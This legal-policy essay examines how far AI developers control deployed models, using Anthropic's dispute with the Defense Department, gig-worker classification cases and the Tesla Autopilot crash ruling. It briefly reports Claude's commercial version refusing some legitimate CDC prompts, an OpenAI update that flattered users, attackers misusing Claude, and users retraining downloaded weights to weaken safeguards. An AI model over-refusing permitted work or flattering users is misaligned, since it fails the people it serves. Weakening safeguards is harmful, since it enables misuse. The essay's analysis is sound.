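American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account of what happened next. From March 2025 the Defense Department used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. The usage policy for the Department was looser than the commercial one and allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but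 it still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

In autumn 2025 the Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, told Anthropic to remove every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI would make possible. The Department replied, in effect, that the law, not a supplier, should limit what the military does. At a meeting in February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth said that other suppliers had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over the Department.

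Hegseth's worry had some basis. Emil Michael, the official who negotiated with Anthropic, declared that its leaders had suggested in December that the Department call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the two rules. No commander would want to wait for a supplier to answer a call. Thayer (2026) argues more broadly, in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, that military planners face uncertainty whenever a supplier of critical AI reserves control over lawful uses. But the Department could buy from someone else, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch.

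Hegseth set a deadline of 27 February. He said that if Anthropic refused, the Department would label it a supply chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because one treats the company as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving agencies such as the Department six months to phase it out, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. The Department formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in early March.

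### Two courts on what Anthropic controls

The Department relied on two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. The first concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a military system. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August 2026. She held that openly insisting on a contract term was not sabotage or subversion, and that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. She accepted that the Department was free to choose another supplier.

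Her findings about the technology matter more for liability. The government had at first warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off or alter it in the middle of an operation. According to the evidence before Lin, Anthropic cannot access, change or disable the model after providing it, and cannot see the Department's prompts. Claude Gov records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic cannot read the scores, and the software that produces them cannot intervene. Lin therefore called the usage policy "a purely contractual limit".

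Much of this evidence came from Anthropic's head of public sector, and Anthropic had an interest in appearing powerless, but the government did not rebut the evidence. It fell back on the narrower argument that Anthropic might deliberately corrupt a future version of the model.

The other court, the D.C. Circuit federal appeals court in Washington, was more receptive to that concern. On 25 September it upheld a separate designation by two votes to one. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority read the second statute, from 2018, to cover the risk that any person may "manipulate" a product to deny its function, whatever the motive. Anthropic said that it had no "kill switch". The majority answered that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour by training each new version, and that the Department could not use AI systems "trapped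 in amber". Judge Henderson dissented because she thought that neighbouring words such as "sabotage" limited the statute to deceptive acts and excluded a supplier's honest enforcement of its terms.

The two courts largely described Anthropic's control at different times. Anthropic has no control over the copy the Department is already running, but it has a great deal over the next version it supplies. An injury claim would have to distinguish between the two. If the running copy made a fatal mistake, Anthropic could not have intervened that day, but it might have found the fault in its own testing months earlier. The Department also tests each version before approving it, so it would have had a chance to find the fault. Neither court had to decide who would pay for such an injury, because both cases concern what the government may do to a supplier.

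The D.C. Circuit's ruling leaves the second designation in force. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought on 20 November that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case.

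In September, *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the Pentagon had already moved 90 per cent of its classified AI work off Anthropic's models, and *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the rest would soon follow.

Keeping the two restrictions was therefore costly. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* notes that Anthropic gave the court evidence of possible cancellations worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. Few customers can retaliate as a government can, but any large customer can switch to a developer with looser rules, so the strictness of a usage policy is limited by how much business the developer can afford to lose.

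### Claude in the Maven targeting system

The United States went to war with Iran on 28 February, the day after Trump's order, while the military was still using Claude. It reportedly ran Claude in systems including Maven, Palantir's targeting software. During the war, a strike killed about 120 children at an Iranian school. *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school* (Stan, 2026) reported in June that Amodei did not know what role Claude had played in the strike.

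It may have played no role. Either way, Amodei's answer is consistent with Lin's finding that Anthropic could not observe the work of a system it had set rules for.

Anthropic's ban on lethal autonomous warfare is hard to apply. Suppose a targeting system used Claude to rank a hundred possible targets and an officer approved the list. A human made the decision if the officer checked each target, but that is much less clear if she approved them all in a minute. Only someone with the system's records could tell which happened. Anthropic has no access to those records, so it could neither enforce its ban nor learn from a mistake in time to correct the next version. The Department could do both, but it may have strong reasons to keep the records secret.

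### Copies that nobody can recall

Some developers give up even more control by publishing a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who downloads them can run the model on their own computers. The developer can release a better version later, but it cannot recall the copies, see what people do with them or suspend anyone. It can still set rules, as Meta does with the acceptable use policy for its Llama models. But downloaded copies don't have to run on Meta's servers, so Meta cannot use its servers to enforce the policy, and a user with modest technical skill can retrain a copy to weaken its safeguards.

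| How the customer gets the model | Can the developer change the running model? | Can it see how people use it? | Can it cut them off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes, within hours or days | Usually | Yes |
| API on the developer's servers | It can retire a fixed version, normally with notice | Depends on settings and contract | Yes |
| Claude Gov on Defense Department systems | No, but it trains the next version | No | No, but it can decline to supply the next version |
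| Downloaded weights | No | No | No |

Claude Gov and ChatGPT are both commercial services from companies that keep their model weights private, but Claude Gov is closer to the last row than to the first. We can therefore infer little from the fact that a model is "closed" about what its developer could have done on the day of an injury.

If the clinic downloaded a model, the version would never change without its consent, and patients' questions would stay on its own machines. But the clinic would lose the only other company that might notice and repair a fault. The case for making the clinic pay is stronger than under an API contract. The developer's responsibility would depend mainly on what it did before publication, including its testing and warnings.

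If developers were liable only for the control they keep, they could easily escape liability by publishing the weights, which is the one form of release they cannot undo. Similarly, a company could avoid a duty of care by never issuing updates. Courts could reduce this problem by expecting more care before a release that the developer knows it cannot undo.

### How much developers can see

A developer could object that its control over API customers is weaker than the table suggests. Hospitals and law firms do not want a software company reading their records, so OpenAI and Anthropic both offer some business customers arrangements under which they do not store prompts or outputs. A reseller can also come between the developer and the deployer, as when the clinic bought its model from a cloud company. Even with full access to the text, a developer often cannot tell what a request is for, since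 a nursing student and a poisoner might ask the same question about warfarin.

Stricter filters against dangerous biology can easily get in the way of people whose job is to prevent disease. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix this. The district court found no sign of malice or carelessness in the episode.

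These are good reasons not to hold a developer responsible for every customer's secret purposes, but developers do catch some misuse. Commercial Claude has safeguards that detect harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that it had found and banned accounts that a group it linked to the Chinese state was using to attack about thirty organisations with Claude. The attackers had already succeeded in a few cases, so the monitoring limited the damage but did not prevent it.

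The objection is much weaker when the fault is the developer's own. OpenAI looked at feedback and usage across the whole service and discovered within two days that its April update was flattering people. It did not need to work out any individual's motives. A developer that stores no prompts from its business customers would find this harder, but it could still run the same tests on every new version and ask customers to report unusual answers.

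Developers can sometimes learn about failures without seeing private data. Claude Gov already calculates a risk score for each prompt without showing Anthropic the text. A contract could require the customer to review the highest-scoring prompts and report serious failures to the developer, with confidential details removed. The Defense Department might refuse such a term for classified work. A clinic would have less reason to refuse, and if its chatbot was getting drug interactions wrong, its report would reach the company that can retrain the model.

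## Uber and Amazon drivers: when courts look past the contract

For more than a century, businesses have tried to avoid responsibility for their workers by calling them independent contractors. Courts and legislatures responded with tests for whether a company controls its workers enough to be responsible for them, whatever the contract says. These tests are the law's most developed attempt to measure control, though nobody wrote them with software in mind.

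### Why the label matters

American employers must pay most employees a minimum wage and overtime, but they don't owe these to independent contractors, who in theory run separate businesses. Misclassification means labelling a worker an independent contractor when the law would treat them as an employee.

Whether a driver is classed as an employee or a contractor also matters to the people the driver injures. An employer is vicariously liable for an employee's careless driving but usually not for a contractor's. On New Year's Eve 2013, an Uber driver killed six-year-old Sofia Liu at a crossing in San Francisco. Cunningham-Parmeter, in *When Amazon Drivers Kill*, recounts that Uber answered the family's lawsuit by calling itself a "technology company" that did not employ drivers. Amazon made a similar argument after a van delivering its packages killed Telesfora Escamilla at a crossing in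 Chicago, blaming third parties outside its "direction or control". Uber settled with the Liu family in 2015, so its argument was never tested in that case. Where the argument succeeds, the family can still sue the driver, but few drivers could pay the damages for a death.

Courts typically use the same test of control for wage claims and crash claims, and Cunningham-Parmeter objects that they rarely consider why control matters in each. Wage law protects the worker, while vicarious liability compensates outsiders and gives the company a reason to prevent accidents. These different purposes can lead to different answers about the same driver. Her freedom to choose her own hours is relevant to her wage claim, but it doesn't protect a pedestrian if the app gives the driver two minutes to deliver each package.

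### From Borello to the ABC test

American courts traditionally weigh a list of factors. In 1958 a group of senior lawyers published an influential summary of the case law, the *Restatement (Second) of Agency*. It defined a servant, the old word for an employee, as someone subject to another's "control or right to control" over the physical conduct of the work, and listed ten factors. Harper (2019), in *Using the Anglo-American Respondeat Superior Principle to Assign Responsibility*, complains that the *Restatement* gave judges great discretion and left lawyers very uncertain, partly because it did not explain how the factors related to the main definition.

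The California Supreme Court adapted the list in *S. G. Borello & Sons v. Department of Industrial Relations* (1989). Borello grew cucumbers and hired migrant families to harvest them under printed contracts that described them as self-employed "share farmers". They received half the proceeds and set their own hours. The court put most weight on the right to control how the work was done, but also considered:

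- whether the hirer could dismiss the worker at will
- whether the worker had a distinct occupation or business
- whether people in that trade usually worked under supervision
- how much skill the work required
- who supplied the tools and the workplace
- how long the relationship would last
- whether payment was by time or by the job
- whether the work was part of the hirer's regular business
- what relationship the parties believed they were creating

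Borello argued that it did not supervise the picking. The court replied that picking cucumbers needs little supervision, and that Borello kept all the control it needed by running the farm as a whole. A business could not divide production into small steps and then deny that it controlled how workers performed one of them. The court held that the families were employees covered by the state's workers' compensation law.

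A company that wants to know where it stands gets limited help from a list like this, since two judges can weigh the same factors differently. In *Dynamex Operations West v. Superior Court* (2018), the same court adopted a stricter test for many wage claims. Dynamex, a delivery company, had turned its employed drivers into contractors in 2004. Under what lawyers call the ABC test, the worker is an employee unless the company proves all three of the following, which Dagan and Fisk, in *Independent Contractors and the ABCs of Contract Law*, quote in full from the version now in California's Labor Code:

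- **A:** The worker is free from the company's control and direction, both under the contract and in fact.
- **B:** The work is outside the usual course of the company's business.
- **C:** The worker customarily runs an independent trade or business of the same kind.

A plumber who repairs the sink at Dynamex's office would pass all three parts, but a driver would fail part B no matter how little Dynamex supervised her, because delivering packages is Dynamex's business. The test's main advantage over *Borello* is that a company cannot escape it just by giving fewer orders.

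Opponents argue that the ABC test interferes with freedom of contract and classifies people who prefer to work for themselves as employees. Dagan and Fisk answer the first objection by arguing that a fair law of contract already includes minimum terms for work, so the test only stops companies from using contracts to avoid those terms. The second objection is stronger, because California extended the test by statute in 2019 and within a year had to exempt more occupations, including many musicians and freelance writers.

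### How the UK Supreme Court classified Uber's drivers

According to its standard terms in Britain, Uber was only a booking agent, and each driver contracted directly with the passenger. Yaseen Aslam, James Farrar and other drivers claimed to be "workers", an intermediate category in British law for people who have a right to the minimum wage and paid holiday but not to everything an employee gets.

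In the UK Supreme Court's *Uber BV and others v Aslam and others* (2021), Lord Leggatt, with whom the other judges agreed, refused to treat the written contract as the starting point. Parliament passed the employment statutes to protect people who cannot negotiate their terms. If those terms decided who had protection, a company could opt out simply by writing them carefully. He looked instead at what happened in practice, and emphasised five features:

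1. **Pay.** Uber set the fares, and drivers could affect their earnings only by choosing when and how much to work.
2. **Terms.** Drivers had to accept Uber's contract to use the app, and as CMS's *The Supreme Court rules that Uber drivers are workers* notes, they had no practical way to negotiate.
3. **Choice of work.** Uber withheld the destination until pick-up and monitored how often drivers refused trips. According to the UK Supreme Court's press summary, it logged off those who refused too many for ten minutes.
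4. **Performance.** Uber vetted the cars and used its app to direct the route. It also collected ratings from passengers, which it used as a private management tool, according to SCL's *Uber's app means drivers are workers, says Supreme Court*. A driver with a low average could lose access to the app.
5. **Customers.** Uber limited contact between drivers and passengers, which stopped drivers from building up customers of their own.

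The court accepted that drivers' freedom to choose when to work gave them real independence, but it still treated them as workers once they had logged on. By analogy, a deployer's freedom to leave a developer does not determine how much control the developer has while the deployer stays.

According to Stevens & Bolton's *Landmark ruling for gig economy*, Uber first responded that the decision applied only to a small group of drivers who had used the app in 2016. A month later, it announced that it would treat all its British drivers as workers.

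The ruling did not make Uber liable for its drivers' crashes. In a 2020 case about Barclays Bank, Lady Hale had declined to tie vicarious liability to the statutory category of worker, so a pedestrian injured by an Uber driver in Britain would have to argue separately that Uber was liable.

### Proposition 22 and the new rules

Uber and other app companies spent about $200 million campaigning for Proposition 22, a ballot measure that California voters passed in November 2020. It treats app-based drivers as contractors if the company meets certain conditions. The company may not set drivers' hours, require them to accept any particular request, or stop them from working for a rival, but it may still set prices and use ratings. In return, drivers get guaranteed minimum pay for time spent on jobs, though not for time spent waiting, and some help with health insurance. The California Supreme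 Court upheld the measure in 2024.

Proposition 22 also requires delivery companies to provide $1 million of insurance for people whom couriers injure while on a job, if the courier's own insurance does not apply. California had passed a similar law for ride-hailing companies after Sofia Liu's death. A legislature can therefore make sure that injured people are compensated without deciding whether the workers are employees. However, the insurance pays nothing beyond its limit, even if a person's injuries cost more.

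The federal test for wages, which asks whether a worker depends economically on the company or is really in business for themselves, is changing too. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Final Rule* (2026), announced on 19 November, replaces a Biden-era rule from 2024 and leaves stricter state laws in place. It takes effect on 22 January 2027, according to WisBusiness' *New federal rule reduces ambiguity for worker classification* (2026). The 2024 rule had six unranked factors, while the new one has five and gives most weight to two: control over the work, and the worker's opportunity for profit or loss (Randall, *DOL finalizes independent contractor rule, easing advisor classification fears*, 2026). Courts may not follow the new rule closely. It carries less weight than earlier versions, according to Reed Smith's *DOL proposes new rule on independent contractor classification*, because in 2024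 the US Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to agencies' interpretations of unclear statutes.

In the European Union, by contrast, the Platform Work Directive of 2024 requires national law to presume that someone working through a digital platform is an employee where the facts indicate direction and control. The platform then has to prove otherwise. But Global Workplace Law & Policy's *Implementing the Presumption of Employment of the Platform Work Directive* (2025) notes that earlier drafts contained a single presumption for the whole EU, while the final text leaves each country to write one that fits its own concept of employment. Couriers for the same platform could therefore count as employees in one country but not in another.

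Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline of 2 December 2026, according to Haász (2026) in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre*. Malta and Cyprus already had laws giving platform workers an employment status, while Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had implemented parts of the directive. About ten other countries had finished consultations or published plans. Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) warn in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* that late countries risk fines. Meanwhile, a courier in one of these countries generally cannot use the directive against a private platform, because directives bind governments, not companies, so she has to rely on existing national law.

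### Amazon's delivery partners

Uber contracts with each driver. In its main delivery network, Amazon contracts with small firms, which it calls Delivery Service Partners, and these firms hire the drivers. Dagan and Fisk describe hiring through an intermediary as the other main way to keep a workforce without the legal duties of an employer. This can work even under the ABC test, because the drivers may be employees of the small firm and the dispute is about whether they are also Amazon's. Massachusetts's highest court held in 2021 that the ABC test does not apply to that question.

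In practice, Amazon controls much of the driver's day. Its software plans the route and the order of the stops, and its app tracks progress. Since 2021 it has used cameras in the vans to detect behavior such as speeding, hard braking and looking at a phone. It also scores the delivery firms' performance. A 2016 Labor Department report cited by Cunningham-Parmeter found that Amazon's orders to its logistics firms at the time determined the drivers' wages, vans, scanners and vests.

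Amazon's contracts put the cost of accidents on its delivery contractors. *The Gig Is Rigged* (McPeak, 2024) cites an Amazon manager's testimony that these contractors must accept liability for "all loss or damage to personal property or bodily harm including death". They must also carry liability insurance and pay Amazon's legal fees in lawsuits over crashes. Journalists found more than 60 serious crashes involving Amazon's delivery contractors between 2015 and 2019, ten of them fatal. The true number is probably higher because public records often do not show that a van was carrying Amazon's packages.

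Injured people have had mixed results suing Amazon. A Los Angeles judge refused to dismiss a claim in *Young v. NEA Deliver* (2018), but a federal court in Pennsylvania dismissed one in *Hoffee v. AAC Transportation* (2019). Cunningham-Parmeter thinks such results are unpredictable because judges measure control without considering its purpose, though the two cases may also have differed in their facts and in the state law that applied.

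In 2024 a jury in Gwinnett County, Georgia, awarded $16.2 million to the family of a boy run over by a driver for Fly Fella Logistics, one of Amazon's partners. The jury assigned 85 per cent of the fault to Amazon, making its share of the award about $13.8 million. If an indemnity like the one McPeak describes covered that share, Amazon could try to recover it from the small firm. The firm almost certainly could not pay that much, so Amazon would recover little beyond the firm's insurance, and the attempt could easily bankrupt the firm.

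Labour authorities have also considered who controls the drivers. In 2023 drivers at Battle-Tested Strategies, a delivery partner in Palmdale, California, formed a union, and Amazon ended the firm's contract. In August 2024 a regional director of the National Labor Relations Board found merit in the claim that Amazon was their joint employer. This finding allowed the board's lawyers to bring a case but did not decide the issue. A court has ruled on the status of Amazon Flex drivers, who contract directly with Amazon and use their own cars. In 2023 a Wisconsin appeals court held that they were employees for the purposes of unemployment insurance.

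Germany has a similar structure in food delivery. In *Employees without Employers*, Bronowicka and Kocher (2026) support a ban on subcontracting and report that the Bundesrat, which represents the German states, wants platforms to employ their couriers directly. The EU directive is milder. It requires governments to give an intermediary's workers the same protection as those who contract with the platform, using joint and several liability where appropriate. Under such liability, a courier could claim wages from the platform if the intermediary cannot pay them.

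### Franchises and control over the harmful conduct

A franchisee owns its business but runs it under another company's name and rules. Those rules can be very detailed, so if any kind of control created liability, franchisors would be liable for nearly everything that happened in their franchisees' outlets.

Taylor Patterson, a teenager who worked at a franchised Domino's store, sued Domino's and the store's owner, alleging that her supervisor had sexually harassed her. Domino's had rules on how to make, present and deliver the pizza, but the owner chose, trained and disciplined the staff. In *Patterson v. Domino's Pizza* (2014), the California Supreme Court held by four votes to three that Domino's was not liable. The court held that a franchisor can be liable for how a franchisee's employees treat each other only if it has retained or assumed control over matters such as hiring, supervision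 and discipline.

The dissenting judges thought a jury should have decided whether Domino's actually had that control. The owner had testified that a Domino's representative told him to get rid of the supervisor, and that he felt he had to obey. The majority and the dissenters therefore disagreed mostly about the evidence. Both looked for control over how staff were treated rather than control over the recipe.

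The result can change with the kind of harm. In *Parker v. Domino's Pizza* (1993), a driver for a Florida franchisee was involved in a crash. A state appeals court held that a jury could find Domino's liable, partly because its manual covered deliveries in detail. In a separate case against Domino's that year, a St Louis jury awarded nearly $79 million to a woman hit by a delivery driver, and the company dropped its promise to deliver within 30 minutes. The promise had given drivers a reason to speed, so Domino's could reduce the risk by dropping it, without managing every driver.

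### Applying the tests to a rented model

The tests can be applied to AI by treating the developer as the hirer and the clinic as the worker. The question is whether the clinic is really an independent business, or whether the developer controls so much of the chatbot that the developer should be responsible for the harm. The table shows how the *Borello* factors apply if the clinic buys the model directly from the developer on standard terms.

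| Factor | The clinic and the developer | Points to the developer's responsibility? |
|---|---|---|
| Control over how the work is done | The developer shapes the model's answers; the clinic writes the prompt and decides whether a nurse checks them | Partly |
| Ending the relationship at will | Anthropic can end the contract on 30 days' notice without giving a reason | Yes |
| Distinct business | The clinic treats patients under its own name | No |
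| Usual supervision | Clinics do not normally work under a software supplier's supervision | No |
| Skill | The clinic has medical expertise; only the developer can retrain the model | Partly |
| Tools and workplace | The developer supplies the model and servers; the clinic supplies the website | Mostly |
| Length of relationship | Open-ended | Weakly |
| Method of payment | The clinic pays the developer | No |
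| Regular business of the hirer | The developer sells access to models and does not run clinics | Mostly no |
| What the parties believed | They signed as supplier and customer | No |

The clinic looks like an independent business, and it would probably pass most of the ABC test too. It has an established trade, so it satisfies part C. It probably satisfies part B because medical care is outside the usual business of a company that sells general-purpose models, though this is less certain for OpenAI, which sells a version of ChatGPT for healthcare. Part A is the hardest to satisfy because the developer can change overnight how the clinic's chatbot answers patients, even though it does not tell the clinic how to treat them.

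The five features from the Uber case give a similar result. The developer imposes its terms and largely determines the quality of the answers. But the clinic sets its own prices, chooses its patients, can speak to them whenever it likes, and isn't penalized for sending the model fewer questions.

Other deployers are much more like Uber's drivers. One example is a person who builds a GPT, a customised version of ChatGPT, for OpenAI's own store. OpenAI runs the app, sets the subscription price, deals with the customers and can remove the GPT without notice. If the builder has no other business, part C of the ABC test would be hard to satisfy. A court that looked only at the word "builder" in the contract could miss how little of the product that person controls.

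In the clinic's case, the approach in *Patterson* is more useful than counting factors because it emphasizes control over the particular conduct that caused the harm. If the patient was hurt because an update removed the warfarin warning, the developer controlled that change. If the clinic promised patients that a nurse would check every answer and then let the nurse go, the clinic controlled that decision. If the shorter replies and the reassuring prompt together caused the harm, each company controlled part of the cause.

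### Where the comparison fails

A worker serves the company that controls her. With AI this is reversed, because the developer supplies a service that the deployer pays for. Harper argues that an employer should be liable because the worker's duties serve its interests, so it should bear the costs of the work along with the benefits. The clinic's chatbot mainly serves the clinic. The developer earns a fee each time a patient asks a question, but the electricity company also earns money from each question. By this reasoning, the clinic looks more like the employer and the model more like its worker. Some courts have begun to consider this possibility by treating software vendors as agents of their customers.

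Harper's argument still gives some support to claims against developers. The owner of a custom chatbot in OpenAI's store helps attract people to OpenAI's product, so the owner's interests are fairly closely aligned with OpenAI's. But a hospital that negotiates its own contract and could switch to a competitor is pursuing its own interests.

The two areas of law also protect different people. Employment law protects the party under control. Aslam and Farrar wanted better treatment from the company that controlled them, and their weak bargaining position was a good reason to ignore the contract. The patient on warfarin is outside the relationship between the developer and the clinic, and her claim does not depend on whether the clinic deserves sympathy. A finding that the developer controlled the clinic would not by itself excuse the clinic, and might only allow her to sue the developer as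 well.

Many Uber drivers have one car and no lawyer, but a deployer may be a bank or a national health service with more lawyers than the developer. Courts have less reason to release such a customer from an indemnity it agreed to. The reasons to compensate an injured patient are the same whatever the clinic's size, but finding another defendant is less urgent when the clinic is large, because it can pay.

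Because of these differences, a court is unlikely to declare a deployer to be the developer's employee. The tests are more useful as guides to evidence, because they give a court a reason to check whether a "sole responsibility" clause matches what the companies actually did.

### Will companies give up useful control?

A serious objection to all of these tests is that a company can reduce its liability by controlling less, even where its control was preventing harm. Amazon said in 2021 that accidents fell by almost half in a trial of its van cameras. The figure is Amazon's own, but cameras that catch drivers looking at their phones could well prevent crashes. If a victim's lawyer can use the cameras as proof that Amazon supervises the drivers, Amazon has a reason to remove the cameras.

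Companies adjust to these rules. After *Uber v Aslam*, Stevens & Bolton report, Uber emphasised that it had changed its business since 2016 and that drivers could now see the price and destination of a trip. In that case, giving up control helped the drivers. The outcome was less good in Spain, which passed a law in 2021 to make food couriers employees. Glovo, the largest platform, kept using self-employed riders, according to EUobserver. Social Europe's *EU pushes to reclassify platform workers but how will platforms react* describes how one company there changed its operations in ways that did little to make riders more independent. Glovo did not announce that it would employ its riders until December 2024, after heavy fines.

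For AI, the relevant control might be monitoring. Suppose a developer's customers cause 30 injuries a year, each costing $300,000, and that monitoring for $1 million a year would prevent ten of them. If the developer is liable only when it monitors, then with monitoring it pays $1 million for the system and $6 million for the remaining 20 injuries, or $7 million a year. Without monitoring it pays nothing, but ten more people are hurt each year.

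The natural reply is that liability can attach to the power to control, whether or not the company uses it. In the example, a developer that could have monitored but didn't would owe $9 million, so monitoring would save it $2 million. The idea is an old one, reflected in the *Restatement*'s phrase "control or right to control". As Harper notes, the *Restatement* also recognised that a ship's captain or a skilled craftsman could be a servant even if the employer neither knew enough to interfere nor wished to.

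The US Labor Department's February proposal for a new wage rule, in the Federal Register (2026), tends toward the opposite view. It stated that a contractual power to supervise "may be of little relevance" if the company never uses it. That may be reasonable for wages, since an unused power does not restrict the worker, but it would be a poor rule for injuries, which can happen because a company failed to use its power.

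Another part of the proposal fits injury cases better. Requiring a contractor to meet health and safety standards, obey the law or carry insurance would not count as control. Under the 2024 rule it sometimes could, according to the National Law Review (2026). A similar exception for AI would let a developer ban unsupervised medical advice or scan for dangerous answers without giving lawyers new evidence that it ran the clinic's business. But companies would be tempted to call all their controls safety measures. Amazon's cameras may prevent crashes, but Amazon can also use the recordings to discipline drivers. A court could address this by refusing to treat a safety measure as proof of general control, while still holding the company liable if it ran that measure carelessly.

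A problem with liability for unused power is that a company can avoid it by giving up the power. A developer that would owe $9 million for ignoring its logs might choose not to keep any, or might publish the model's weights. Part B of the ABC test avoids this problem for delivery companies because it depends on what business they are in, and Dynamex could not stop delivering packages. The equivalent in AI would be to make developers liable for defective models because they sell them, regardless of how much they supervise their use.

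It would also be unfair to make a developer pay for every injury it could theoretically have prevented. Domino's could have written rules on harassment into its franchise contracts, and Qualcomm could have shut down every circuit before the contractor's team arrived. In both cases the court thought someone closer to the danger had a better chance of preventing it. A sensible middle position is to hold a company responsible for failing to use its power when it knew of the danger, or would have known with reasonable care, and could have reduced it at a reasonable cost. A developer that hears from several clinics that its model misses drug interactions would then not avoid responsibility by leaving the model alone.

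## Tesla Autopilot: updates from the maker, blame on the driver

Tesla can change how its cars drive after selling them, much as OpenAI can change ChatGPT, and it records how owners use the cars. But under Tesla's manual, the driver is responsible for avoiding collisions. *Benavides v. Tesla* concerned two people who had signed no agreement with Tesla and were standing beside a parked car. A Florida jury put two thirds of the fault on the driver, yet Tesla ended up owing about $243 million.

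### The crash on Card Sound Road

The fullest account of the crash is in the *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), a pre-trial ruling by Judge Beth Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S with Autopilot on along a two-lane rural road in Key Largo, a few miles from his home. Autopilot combines cruise control with automatic steering within the lane. Engineers class it as "Level 2", meaning the driver must supervise it constantly.

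The cruise control limited the car to 45 miles per hour on that road, but McGee pressed the accelerator and took it to 62. About a minute before the crash, a dashboard message warned that the cruise control would not brake while he pressed the accelerator, but the car continued to steer itself.

Then McGee dropped his phone and reached down for it. The road ended at a T-junction with a stop sign. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and her boyfriend Dillon Angulo were standing beside a Chevrolet Tahoe parked beyond the junction. Tesla's software detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but did not sound an alarm or brake. Autopilot shut itself off 1.65 seconds before the impact, with only a visual alert. The collision pushed the Tahoe into the couple, killing Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Angulo.

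McGee told the emergency operator that he hadn't been looking. He later accepted that watching for stop signs was his job, and that he would have had a clear view for at least 1,000 feet. But he also testified that he had thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would avoid crashes.

Nobody fully established why the car didn't brake. Its emergency braking could work at up to 90 miles per hour. Tesla (2025) argued after the trial that no car on sale in 2019 would have stopped for an object outside its lane while the driver was pressing the accelerator. Mary Cummings, a robotics professor who testified for the victims, could not tell whether Autopilot had suppressed the emergency brake or the brake had failed on its own, because the two systems were so closely connected. The stronger case against Tesla concerned its conduct in the months and years before the crash.

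### What Tesla controlled

Tesla decided where Autopilot would switch on. It told drivers in its manual to use the steering feature only on highways and limited-access roads, and not where pedestrians might be present. But the software let McGee use it on Card Sound Road. After a fatal Autopilot crash in 2016, the National Transportation Safety Board recommended that six carmakers, including Tesla, restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for. The board investigates accidents but cannot order changes, and Tesla did not respond to the recommendation.

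Tesla also decided how closely to check that drivers were paying attention. The car sensed whether McGee's hands were on the wheel and, after repeated warnings, locked him out of Autopilot. In three months of ownership he had 23 of these "strikeouts". He often pulled over, shifted into Park and back into Drive, and resumed using Autopilot. On his last trip he had already had one strikeout and was one warning chime away from another. Tesla recorded all this but did not significantly restrict his use of the system.

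The manual could not make up for that. McGee hadn't read it, and even a driver who has read a warning can become inattentive when a machine does most of the driving. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024), the closing summary of an investigation by the federal car safety regulator, analysed 956 reported crashes. Investigators set aside about half, mostly because the data were insufficient, Autopilot was off or the other vehicle was at fault. In 211 of the remaining 467, a Tesla hit something ahead that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard.

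The regulator concluded that Autopilot encouraged drivers to trust it but did too little to keep them engaged, which led to "foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes". It counted at least 13 fatal crashes in which such misuse apparently played a part. Tesla could therefore have expected behaviour like McGee's. Judging whether driving with Autopilot is more dangerous than driving without it would require comparable crash rates, which these figures do not provide.

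In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars to deal with the problem. It fixed them remotely, with a software update that strengthened the warnings. Cummings thought the updated software would "probably" have locked McGee out of Autopilot on the day of the crash. That is an expert's guess, but it suggests that Tesla could have reduced the danger remotely years earlier. Even after the recall, Tesla did not limit Autopilot to suitable roads. The regulator later noted 20 further crashes and opened a new inquiry into whether the update had worked.

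American courts usually don't let plaintiffs use a later repair as proof of earlier fault, since companies might otherwise be afraid to make repairs. Bloom found enough evidence for a trial on punitive damages without relying on the recall.

Finally, Tesla held the crash data. According to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, an independent researcher recovered data that Tesla had told the plaintiffs did not exist, and in October 2025 Bloom sanctioned the company for "willful" and "deliberate" violations. Electrek is critical of Tesla, and Tesla points out that the court had earlier found no bad faith and no harm to the plaintiffs' case. Even so, the plaintiffs had to hire a specialist to learn what the car had detected. Someone injured by a model running on a developer's servers may have no device to examine.

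### Defective design and inadequate warning

The victims alleged that Autopilot's design was defective because it worked on unsuitable roads, monitored drivers poorly and did not brake for the hazard. Florida courts can ask whether a product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, as well as whether there was a reasonable alternative design. Tesla replied that McGee was the only real cause. Bloom held that an injury can have several legal causes, and that a jury could find that Autopilot had encouraged McGee's complacency.

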